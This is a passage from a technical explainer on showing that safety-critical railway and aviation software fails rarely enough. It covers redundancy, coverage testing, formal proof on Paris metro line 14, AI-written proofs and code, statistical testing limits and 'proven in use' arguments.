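The same limit would apply to the obstacle detector on the example train. If engineers managed to run its neural network on a coded processor, they could be very confident that the processor had multiplied and added the weights correctly. The network could still miss a person on the track, because correct arithmetic with those weights may give the wrong answer. Most discussions of whether a learned component is safe are about this kind of failure, and a figure of 10⁻¹² for the processor does not cover it.

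The figure also does not cover sabotage. Schön points out that a variable's signature stays the same from one cycle to the next, so an attacker who understood the method could copy it and attach it to false data. Preventing this requires cryptography.

### Has anyone certified software to one in 10^12?

No regulator, assessor or manufacturer seems to have said publicly that safety software is certified to one in 10¹². The closest is Chartier's figure, which comes from an RATP engineer and gives failures per hour for one processor without its data links. Dolle says that the French research institute INRETS and the German assessor TÜV InterTraffic certified the Siemens version of the processor under the name Digisafe, and that the systems that use it meet SIL 4. But the SIL 4 band ends at 10⁻⁹ per hour, so a SIL 4 certificate is no evidence for a rate a thousand times lower.

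The number 10⁻¹² also appears in data communications, where Ethernet standards commonly limit the bit error rate to one wrong bit in every 10¹² that the link carries. A link running at 10 gigabits per second carries that many bits in 100 seconds, so at the limit it would produce 36 wrong bits an hour. Most of these are harmless because the receiver detects them and discards the message. Anyone quoting "one in a trillion" for a safety system therefore needs to say whether it is per hour, per bit or per comparison.

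### Multiplying two channels

Engineers can also reach 10⁻¹² with two computers that do the same work and a comparison that stops the train if their outputs differ. Suppose each computer fails with a probability of 10⁻⁶ in a given hour. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

This is somewhat pessimistic, because two computers that fail in different ways will usually disagree, and the comparison will detect the failure. The French company CLEARSY (2022) makes a similar railway computer for SIL 4 applications. Each of its two microcontrollers runs two copies of the program, produced by different compilers, and compares their outputs.

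Shared causes again spoil the multiplication. Schön lists shared power supplies, shared inputs and similar surroundings. If they account for 1% of each computer's failures, the probability of a joint failure becomes:

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹² ≈ 10⁻⁸

The result is ten thousand times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Making each computer ten times more reliable would lower the result only tenfold, not a hundredfold. To keep shared causes from adding more than another 10⁻¹², no more than one failure in a million could have a shared cause. Nobody could confirm such a small share by counting failures, because each computer fails about once in a million hours, so seeing a million failures would take around 10¹² hours of operation.

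The calculation also assumes that someone notices the first failure within the hour. Some faults stay hidden until the computer uses the faulty part. If inspections are 1,000 hours apart and a fault can stay hidden in one channel until the next one, each channel has a probability of about 10⁻³ of failing between inspections. The probability that both fail is then 10⁻⁶ per 1,000 hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, even if no failure has a shared cause.

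Designers can reduce the number of shared causes. Schön describes vehicles with duplicated data connections, or with computers in different places so that local damage does not reach them all. Using processors from different manufacturers helps protect against chip design faults, such as the one that caused some calculation errors in early Pentium processors.

If both computers run the same program, none of this protects against a mistake in it, because their outputs will agree. If such a fault occurs once in ten million hours, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour however good the hardware is. CLEARSY's two compilers protect against a faulty translation, but both translate the same source code. A railway could pay separate teams to write different programs, but Schön advises against it because of the cost and because teams with similar training may choose similar solutions. They would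 also work from the same specification, so any mistake in it would end up in both programs.

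## How is deterministic software shown to be safe enough?

Safety standards assign software a level instead of a failure rate. The level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and higher levels require more checking. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, reserves Level A for programs whose failure could destroy the aircraft. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. Developers must meet each objective, such as having a test for every requirement, but they can mostly choose how.

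In a reply to a comment from Airbus, EASA explained that, for development mistakes, a goal such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. The rigor required of that process corresponds only loosely to the failure-rate target. Failures that Level A software can cause must be a hundred times rarer than those that Level B software can cause (10⁻⁹ per hour against 10⁻⁷), but Level A adds only two objectives and requires independent checks on more of the work. The European railway software standard, EN 50128, requires the same practices for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their failure-rate bands differ by a factor of ten.

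The practices are mostly common sense, applied thoroughly. For the speed computer on the example train, engineers would link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and link every piece of code back to a requirement. A missing link reveals either a forgotten function or code that nobody asked for. These links would not have exposed the problem on the Cambrian line, because nobody had written down that the signaller's screen needed its own source of data. People who did not write the code review it. Static analysis tools examine it without running it, and some can rule out whole classes of fault, such as division by zero.

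### Testing a braking rule

Suppose the speed computer must apply the emergency brake under this rule:

brake if (over the limit AND not slowing down) OR speed message out of date

A logical expression with three yes-or-no conditions has eight possible combinations, which a tester could easily try, but each extra condition doubles the number. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, give figures for five Level A aircraft units containing about 20,000 logical expressions. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. An expression with 36 independent conditions has about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at 100 a second.

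Level A therefore requires a compromise called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. This usually takes at least one more test than there are conditions, so 37 tests might do for 36 conditions. For the braking rule, four are enough:

| Test | Over the limit | Not slowing down | Message out of date | Correct output |
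|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Do not brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Do not brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the train is over the limit, and the output changes. The output also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the second condition, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in the third.

Lower levels have weaker requirements. At Level C, the tests only have to run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, which here takes two tests, such as test 1 and one in which all three answers are no. If a programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the program would still pass both tests, but test 2 would expose the mistake.

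Even full MC/DC can miss a dangerous fault. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

brake if over the limit AND (not slowing down OR speed message out of date)

This version passes all four tests, and they achieve full MC/DC on it. But it ignores an out-of-date message when the train seems to be under the limit. The limit may have dropped since the last message, so the train could run too fast through a restriction without braking.

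A tester working from the requirement would probably have tried a slow train with an old message and found the fault. This is why aviation guidance requires tests to be written from the requirements, and uses coverage only to measure what those tests left out. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests written from the code cannot reveal that a requirement is missing from it.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) argues that the coverage rule has other benefits. Tests that come from the requirements can exercise every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the rule forces people to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. Thomas accepts that MC/DC may find errors that other methods miss, but doubts that it is worth the money.

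### What determinism contributes

The four test results are useful only because the speed computer is deterministic. If it brakes correctly in test 1 today, it will do so tomorrow, given the same inputs and internal state. After correcting a fault, an engineer can rerun the failed test to check the correction. After a failure in service, investigators can replay the recorded inputs and trace the error to a line of code if the records survive, which they did not on the Cambrian line.

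Determinism also lets engineers prove that a program will never be late. This matters because even a correct brake command is dangerous if it arrives too late. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, argue that every piece of code has a true maximum running time, because its possible inputs are finite and the hardware is deterministic at the basic level. Engineers rarely know this maximum, but they can set lower and upper limits on it. The longest running time they measure is a lower limit, and static analysis, which uses a model of the processor, gives an upper limit. Suppose the speed check has to finish within 50 milliseconds, the longest measured run takes 12 milliseconds, and static analysis gives an upper limit of 30. If the processor model is right, the check will always finish in time.

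On modern processors, the calculated maximum can be far above anything engineers observe, because features that speed up the average case are hard to model. Designers of critical systems may therefore avoid some of those features and run tasks on a fixed timetable, which wastes computing power but simplifies the analysis. The model of the processor can also be wrong, for instance if its manual contains an error.

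None of this makes a program correct. The version with the misplaced brackets is deterministic, and it will fail to brake every time a slow train has an old message. Testers can reproduce the fault, but only after someone thinks to test that combination.

### Formal proof on Paris metro line 14

Formal verification covers combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test. RATP adopted it after mathematical proof exposed dangerous bugs in SACEM that testing had missed. According to Bonvoisin, who works for RATP, the operator began funding proof software in 1993. In 1995 it required the supplier of Météor, the system for the driverless line 14, to use the B method. The method's inventor, Jean-Raymond Abrial, had been one of the SACEM experts.

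The B method starts with a formal specification, in which engineers restate the written requirements in mathematical notation. The specification lists the program's data, the operations on them, and properties that must always hold. Chartier gives the example that a train can have a target only if it carries the right equipment, the system has located it, and it is in automatic mode. The engineers then refine the specification in steps, replacing abstract descriptions with more concrete ones until the last version is close enough to ordinary code to translate directly into a programming language.

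Each refinement produces proof obligations. These are mathematical statements that must be true if the new version still does everything the previous one promised. For example, the speed computer's specification might define the permitted speed as the lowest of the line's general limit and all temporary restrictions at the train's position. It does not describe how to find that value. A refinement might go through the list of restrictions one by one and remember the lowest limit so far. The engineers would then have to prove three things:

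- Before the program has looked at any restriction, the remembered value is the general limit.
- If the remembered value is correct after some number of restrictions, it is still correct after one more.
- When the program stops, it has looked at every restriction on the list.

Together these statements prove that the result is correct for a list of any length. If a programmer makes the search stop one restriction too early, the third statement is false, so the proof fails. A test would reveal the mistake only if the last restriction on the list affected the result.

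According to Chartier, the Météor project had 1,150 components and about 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of safety-related Ada code. The engineers proved all 27,800 proof obligations, about one for every three lines of Ada.

The software entered service in 1998, and Bonvoisin reported in 2016 that it had never needed modification. This is an impressive record, but the claim comes from the operator that chose the method and paid for its tools. It also doesn't show that the software has no faults, since a fault that no train had triggered would not have needed correcting.

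RATP's later experience may be more informative. European procurement rules prevented it from insisting on the B method, and EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but also allows developers to rely on testing. RATP therefore developed a way to apply proof to finished software, whatever method the supplier had used. Bonvoisin says that every time RATP did this, it found unsafe bugs that conventional validation had missed, and could correct them before the software entered service. Replacing validation tests with proof also cut the total validation work by about a quarter. He does not say how many bugs there were, and RATP has an interest in promoting its own method.

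Proof also has limits. Nobody can prove that the formal specification captures what the railway needs, because the written requirements are not mathematical. The proof holds only if the program receives correct track data, which RATP checks with a separate tool. The B method applies only to sequential code that runs without interruptions, so it does not cover operating systems or real-time behaviour.

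The proof software may itself contain faults. In its work on signal and points control, RATP used two different translators to turn the design into the prover's language, and had the prover show that the two translations were equivalent. A separate program then checked the log of each proof.

### Proofs written by AI

Few companies have followed RATP, mainly because of the cost. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the expense of writing proofs by hand than to any weakness in the theory. In that project, Claude Code, a general coding agent not specialised for the task, was given whole mathematical statements about programs and wrote complete proofs of them.

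AI agents have quickly become good at this work. *RAIN* (2026) describes an agent that proved more than 90% of the statements in a collection of code published after its language model was released, at much lower cost than general coding agents. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a larger project that used many agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. An operating system is the kind of low-level software that the B method leaves out. The result is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

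No one has to read most of those lines or trust the AI that wrote them. The Rocq checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so people can concentrate on whether the final theorem states what they want and what it assumes. Some other tools provide less assurance. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes one designed to give "empirically accurate" answers without necessarily guaranteeing that they are sound. Such answers could help ordinary developers, but a certifier would have little reason to accept them as proof.

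When proving code takes little effort, the specification becomes the main source of errors. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a large collection of security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for proof. The proofs ruled out whole classes of defect, but in some places the code still did not follow the published encryption standard. Standard test data, trials with other software and human review caught these mistakes. Because writing the code now took little effort, most of the remaining work was specifying it correctly and reviewing it against the standard.

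Lower proof costs could also change what regulators expect. Under the British ALARP rule, disproportionate cost was a reasonable defence for not proving a braking program correct when the proof took specialists years. That defence will be much harder to sustain if agents can do most of the proof work.

### From good practice to a failure rate

Certification targets are failure rates, but a proof or a completed list of objectives is evidence that a program is correct. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should justify claiming a lower failure rate.

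The best answer so far is to treat the absence of faults as something uncertain, to which assessors can give a probability. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call a program "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. This is different from being correct, since a program can meet its written requirements exactly and still cause an accident because the requirements were wrong. More checking makes perfection more probable. A perfect program can't fail, so:

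probability of failure on demand = probability that the program is imperfect × probability that it fails on a demand if it is imperfect

Nuclear regulators in effect set the probability that the program is imperfect to 1, and rely on extensive testing to show that an imperfect program is unlikely to fail. Aviation regulators instead assume that an imperfect program will fail, and rely on development practices to make imperfection unlikely.

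Rushby and colleagues apply the idea to the whole life of a fleet. If *p* is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and *q* is the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight, then:

probability of no failure in *n* flights = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the flights accumulate, but the first stays the same. With *p* at 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of never having a software failure, however much it flies. Software with a known failure rate of one flight in a billion has only about a 90% chance of getting through 100 million flights without a failure. Over that many flights, being fairly sure that software has no faults can therefore give more assurance than knowing that its failure rate is tiny.

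If the software is faulty, it will probably fail early. With *q* at one in 10,000, it is more likely than not to fail within the first 7,000 flights, but a manufacturer might make only 1,000 test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues argue that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and that experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. This seems a fair description of how certification works, although it means that some of the evidence comes from the first passenger flights.

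The same reasoning allows engineers to multiply the figures for two channels without assuming that they fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby pair a complex main channel with a second one so simple that it might be perfect. They assume the worst case, in which any fault in the second channel makes it fail whenever the main channel does. Whether it has a fault does not depend on the input, so difficult inputs do not invalidate the multiplication. If the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. They add another one in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a mistake in the shared safety requirements, for a total of two in 100,000. Improving either channel can at best halve that total.

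All of this depends on the probability that the software is perfect, which nobody knows how to measure. Rushby roughly estimates that Level A software has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect. Checking this by counting the programs that failed would require the complete service histories of tens of thousands of Level A programs. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many systems out of 100 they would expect ever to fail, and checking how many systems in service had never failed. They presented the theory as still needing to be tested.

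Data on defects suggest that perfection is plausible only for small programs. The lowest defect rate Ladkin knew of when he wrote *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) was 0.04 per thousand lines, which the British company Praxis achieved on a smart-card project. At that rate, a program with Météor's 86,000 lines would have three or four defects. If defects are scattered at random, a program can have only about 250 lines for a 99% chance of having no defects. If only one defect in ten is dangerous, it can have about 2,500 lines for the same chance of having no dangerous ones. These figures are old, and machine-checked proof may have improved on them. Still, perfection is much more plausible for a short monitoring program than for a whole control system.

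### What the service record shows

Thomas objects that no evidence links the practices for each level to the failure rate that the level is supposed to achieve. He sees no evidence that following every recommendation for SIL 4 would reliably achieve even SIL 1, which allows a failure rate a thousand times higher. He says one evaluation of aircraft software found no discernible difference in defects between Level A and lower levels. He makes an exception for software that engineers have specified mathematically and proved, although too few such systems exist to confirm the benefit from experience. Ladkin knows of no reliable correlation between following a development process and product quality, and advises companies to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate.

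Still, flight software has a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. But he was unsure how much credit the standard deserved, because aviation also benefits from experienced manufacturers, slow-changing designs and thorough accident investigations. He also found that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, fit that pattern, since the software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to a single faulty sensor. The standard's practices seem to work well for turning requirements into code but much less well for getting the requirements right.

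Railway signalling provides the most direct attempt to measure what SIL 4 achieves. Short, in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, collected published figures on five kinds of equipment: ETCS computers on trains and four makes of electronic interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting signals and routes. Together they had run for about 710 million hours, and Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment. To avoid concluding that the accident rate was zero, he assumed one accident, which gives:

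1 ÷ 710 million hours ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour

SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident, so an accident rate that looks like SIL 4 performance can correspond to a lower level. Short had almost no data on dangerous signalling failures, so he used a ratio from trains that passed red signals in Britain between 1992 and 2001, when about one accident occurred for every 500 potentially dangerous cases. If signalling failures are similar, one accident implies about 500 dangerous failures, or 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Allowing for uncertainty in the ratio, Short puts the rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which is the band for SIL 2.

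The figure of 500 failures follows from an assumed single accident, so it does not show that SIL 4 equipment performs only as well as SIL 2 requires. Short had first-hand accounts of only two or three failures. If those were the only ones, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹, comfortably within SIL 4. But there were almost certainly others, because a signal that wrongly shows green for a moment, with no train near it, may leave no trace. The figure of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ is also not a firm upper limit on the accident rate, because equipment with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of running for 710 million hours without an accident.

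Short's total also leaves out much equipment, including the devices that count axles to detect trains. When he includes this equipment, using guesses he considers conservative, the estimated failure rate falls to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this estimate a conjecture. Suppliers and railway operators keep records of dangerous failures that could replace much of the guesswork, but Short does not expect them to publish those records.

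## Can testing demonstrate a failure rate this low?

A new product has no service record like the one Short used, so its manufacturer needs another way to show that it seldom fails. One way is to run the product and count the failures. This works well for a target such as one failure in 1,000 demands, but for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour the test would take hundreds of thousands of years, and the usual ways of shortening it do not help enough to make it practical.

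A program's failures occur at random because its inputs do. If a fixed share of the inputs triggers a fault, then, as Butler and Finelli (1993) explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*:

failures per hour = inputs per hour × probability that an input triggers a fault

The speed computer on the example train might process ten inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour. To stay below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, it would have to get fewer than one input in 36 trillion wrong.

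### How long a test has to run

If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ, then:

probability of no failure in T hours = e^(−λT)

Suppose a computer has run for T hours without failing. Its failure rate could still be high if the testers were lucky, so they have to decide how much luck to allow for. A common choice is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, and therefore:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ T

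A computer with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The required test time is then 3 or 4.6 divided by the target:

| Target (failures per hour) | Failure-free running for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (upper limit of SIL 1) | 34 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 34,200 years | 52,500 years |
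| 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |
| 10⁻¹² | 342 million years | 525 million years |

The same reasoning applies when failures are counted per demand. A system that fails on one demand in 10,000 has a probability of 0.9999ⁿ of passing *n* tests in a row, which drops to 1% after about 46,000 tests. So 46,000 failure-free tests support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 10⁻⁴, and 4,600 support the same claim for 10⁻³.

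Even a very long service record supports only a fairly modest claim about the failure rate. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) reports that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other report of this problem. By the formula above, 8.7 million flights without a failure would show only that it happens on fewer than about one flight in 2.9 million.

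### More copies and faster tests

Testers can save time by running many copies at once. Butler and Finelli took a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours, and calculated how long testers would wait on average for the first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

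Fault-tolerant computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. One failure is also weak evidence of the underlying rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Testers can also supply inputs faster than they arrive in service, which helps most with systems that rarely receive them. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. At that rate, a computer that receives ten inputs a second in service still needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs 16 days.

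Computers have become much faster since 1993. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports a test of a control algorithm already in service that ran about a million cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a hundred cores could process, in less than two weeks, the inputs that would arrive over 342,000 years at ten a second. Checking the answers against a formal specification cut the speed to 320 cases a second per core, so a fully checked test would need about 10,700 cores for a year, which is expensive but possible for a large data centre.

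For a small program, then, the main obstacle is now finding realistic inputs rather than computing power. A simulator would have to generate inputs as varied as those in 342,000 years of real operation. Nobody has observed a railway for long enough to know which situations arise only once in 100 million hours. If the simulator omits one that makes the program fail, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target, and the test cannot reveal it.

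### Extrapolating from debugging

Most programs fail many times during development, and reliability growth models use those failures to predict how reliable the finished version will be. Testers record how long the program runs before each failure and correct the bug responsible. They then fit a curve to the improvement and extend it to the finished version.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. Between the first correction and the sixth, the share of inputs on which one program failed fell from 98% to 0.08%. On the fitted curve, each further correction removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures. To reach 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the testers would have to find and correct 23 bugs. The last bug would affect about one input in 100 trillion, and finding it would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment,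 finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve, which rests on six data points, holds over another 11 powers of ten.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, shows the same diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
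|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the first row and the last, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. After 130 corrections, the program still failed about every 18 minutes.

The reason is that some faults cause failures far more often than others. In a large set of IBM problem reports that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running, while the most troublesome 1% or so would each cause one about every 19 months. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults are harder to find, and correcting them reduces the failure rate by less.

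A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the target. He recommends treating the corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the correction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright. This rule assumes that the correction made no difference, so the failure still counts. Suppose a test plan requires 4,602 demands without a failure, and the program fails on the 100th. Starting again would bring the total to 4,702 demands, while the stricter rule would bring it to 9,229.

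### Writing the program several times

Another approach is to combine several programs, each tested only to a modest level of reliability. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the system's failure probability is then about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

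Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

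Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Every shared fault the researchers had found affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not explain these faults.

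Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero case. One of the affected programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed.

If some inputs are harder than others, even programs written independently will fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs independently gets one in ten of those wrong and all the others right. Each program fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail on one in 10,000, because all the failures are among the hard inputs. Multiplying their failure rates would give one in a million.

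The programmers were students, which might limit what the experiment shows about professional work. Knight and Leveson reply that the most experienced real-time programmer among the students, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the shared mistakes. They reject the assumption of independence but not N-version programming itself. The method can still make a system more reliable, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

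Butler and Finelli add that an experiment of this kind can disprove independence but cannot confirm it at very low failure rates. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably show no joint failures.

AI coding agents have made extra versions much cheaper to write, but the versions still share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by various AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Agents from different companies made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

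Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because having programs vote in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and leaving it out would have reduced the average to 173 without any voting.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among three AI-written versions achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When the same model wrote all the versions, the figure fell below 30%.

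### Where testing is enough

Testing can still support more modest claims. The primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England contains about 100,000 lines of code, and it was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). According to Littlewood, experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a review of the whole plant's safety case showed that this was enough. The tests available at licensing did not represent real demands, so the experts had to rely on judgement. Engineers later ran a statistical test of the size needed to support a claim of one in 10,000. The nuclear regulators' threshold for "extreme caution" is therefore close to the limit of what testing has been able to support.

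A modest failure rate for software can also be more useful than an implausibly low one, because it can show engineers which parts to improve first. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail, or if a mechanical part C fails. B's failure rate is 10⁻² and C's is 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give software an implausibly low figure such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the only part worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for A, then A and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times C's rate, and the engineers should work on them first.

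Testers can try every possible input to a very small program. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has 134 million possible inputs. Testing them all takes less than four hours at 320 tests a second on each of 32 cores. The result holds for any operational profile, but only if the program's output depends solely on the current input.

### Adding prior evidence

Assessors usually have evidence about a program beyond its test results, such as how the developers worked, what the reviewers found and whether anyone proved parts of the code correct. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with a failure-free test. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

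In the simplest version, from Strigini and Povyakalo, in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the assessor states a single number, the probability *p* that the program has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with an unknown probability *x*. After *k* demands without a failure:

chance of *k* more without a failure = [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)²ᵏ] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*)ᵏ]

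The assessor then looks for the value of *x* that makes this chance smallest. If *x* were tiny, the faults would hardly matter, and if it were large, the program would almost certainly have failed already. The worst value is in between, and substituting it gives:

lowest possible chance = 2√*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*)

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults and has seen it handle 10,000 demands. Setting *p* to 0.9 in the formula shows that the assessor can be at least 97.4% sure the program will handle the next 10,000. An assessor who starts out 50% sure can be at least 83% sure. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that someone without useful prior evidence can claim only a 50% chance that a system will run without failure for as long again as it already has.

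This is a gain, but most of it comes from *p*, which is not derived from testing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, propose basing *p* on the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. Salako and Muhammad, who extend the method to more detailed beliefs, acknowledge that for very demanding targets the prior beliefs would have to influence the result strongly. The credibility of a 10⁻⁹ claim then depends mostly on how credible those beliefs are.

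If the program fails even once, the lowest possible chance in the simplest version of the method drops to zero, because the program has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how bad a faulty program might be. Stating more detailed beliefs avoids this, but a conservative analysis still requires much more testing than a conventional one. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, a conventional analysis requires 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. A conservative analysis, using beliefs consistent with the conventional ones, requires 46,861.

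These calculations assume that each test is independent of the last. For the obstacle detector on the example train, a hundred images of the same person on the track are closer to one test than to a hundred. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who is unsure whether tests are independent may have to become less confident as successes accumulate. This is because a very long run of successes may be a sign that each test mostly repeats the one before. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors can still calculate a conservative limit if they state how likely they think the tests are to be correlated.

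### Proven in use

Manufacturers often want to reuse software that has already run for many hours elsewhere, and they offer those hours as evidence that it is "proven in use". Developers of driverless cars argue in a similar way from mileage. The zero-failure formula applies to such records, but only under conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider hard to meet:

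- The new use has exactly the same distribution of inputs as the old one.
- Somebody noticed and recorded every failure.
- The program is deterministic, and nothing left in its memory from one run affects the next.
- The probability of failure stays constant over time.
- No unnoticed feature of the old environment affected the results.

"Exactly the same" is meant literally. Some programs stop doing their normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The old record probably doesn't include that combination. If the combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the program will fail there, even though all the other inputs are unchanged.

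Hidden influences from the environment are just as easy to miss. The developers of one moderately critical program had deliberately avoided making it depend on GPS signals, and they assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Records of failures are often incomplete too. On the Cambrian line, three trains crossed the affected stretch before a driver reported a problem. If people notice only one failure in ten, the upper limit on the failure rate that a clean record supports is ten times higher than the one the formula gives.

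Ladkin and Littlewood also discuss a customer who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than the formula requires. But an operating system's behavior depends on what has happened since it started, so a single "input" is everything it receives from startup to shutdown. The same sequence will almost never occur twice, and the customer has no way to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones. The Linux kernel does not even start from a fixed state, because it uses leftover memory contents to generate random numbers.

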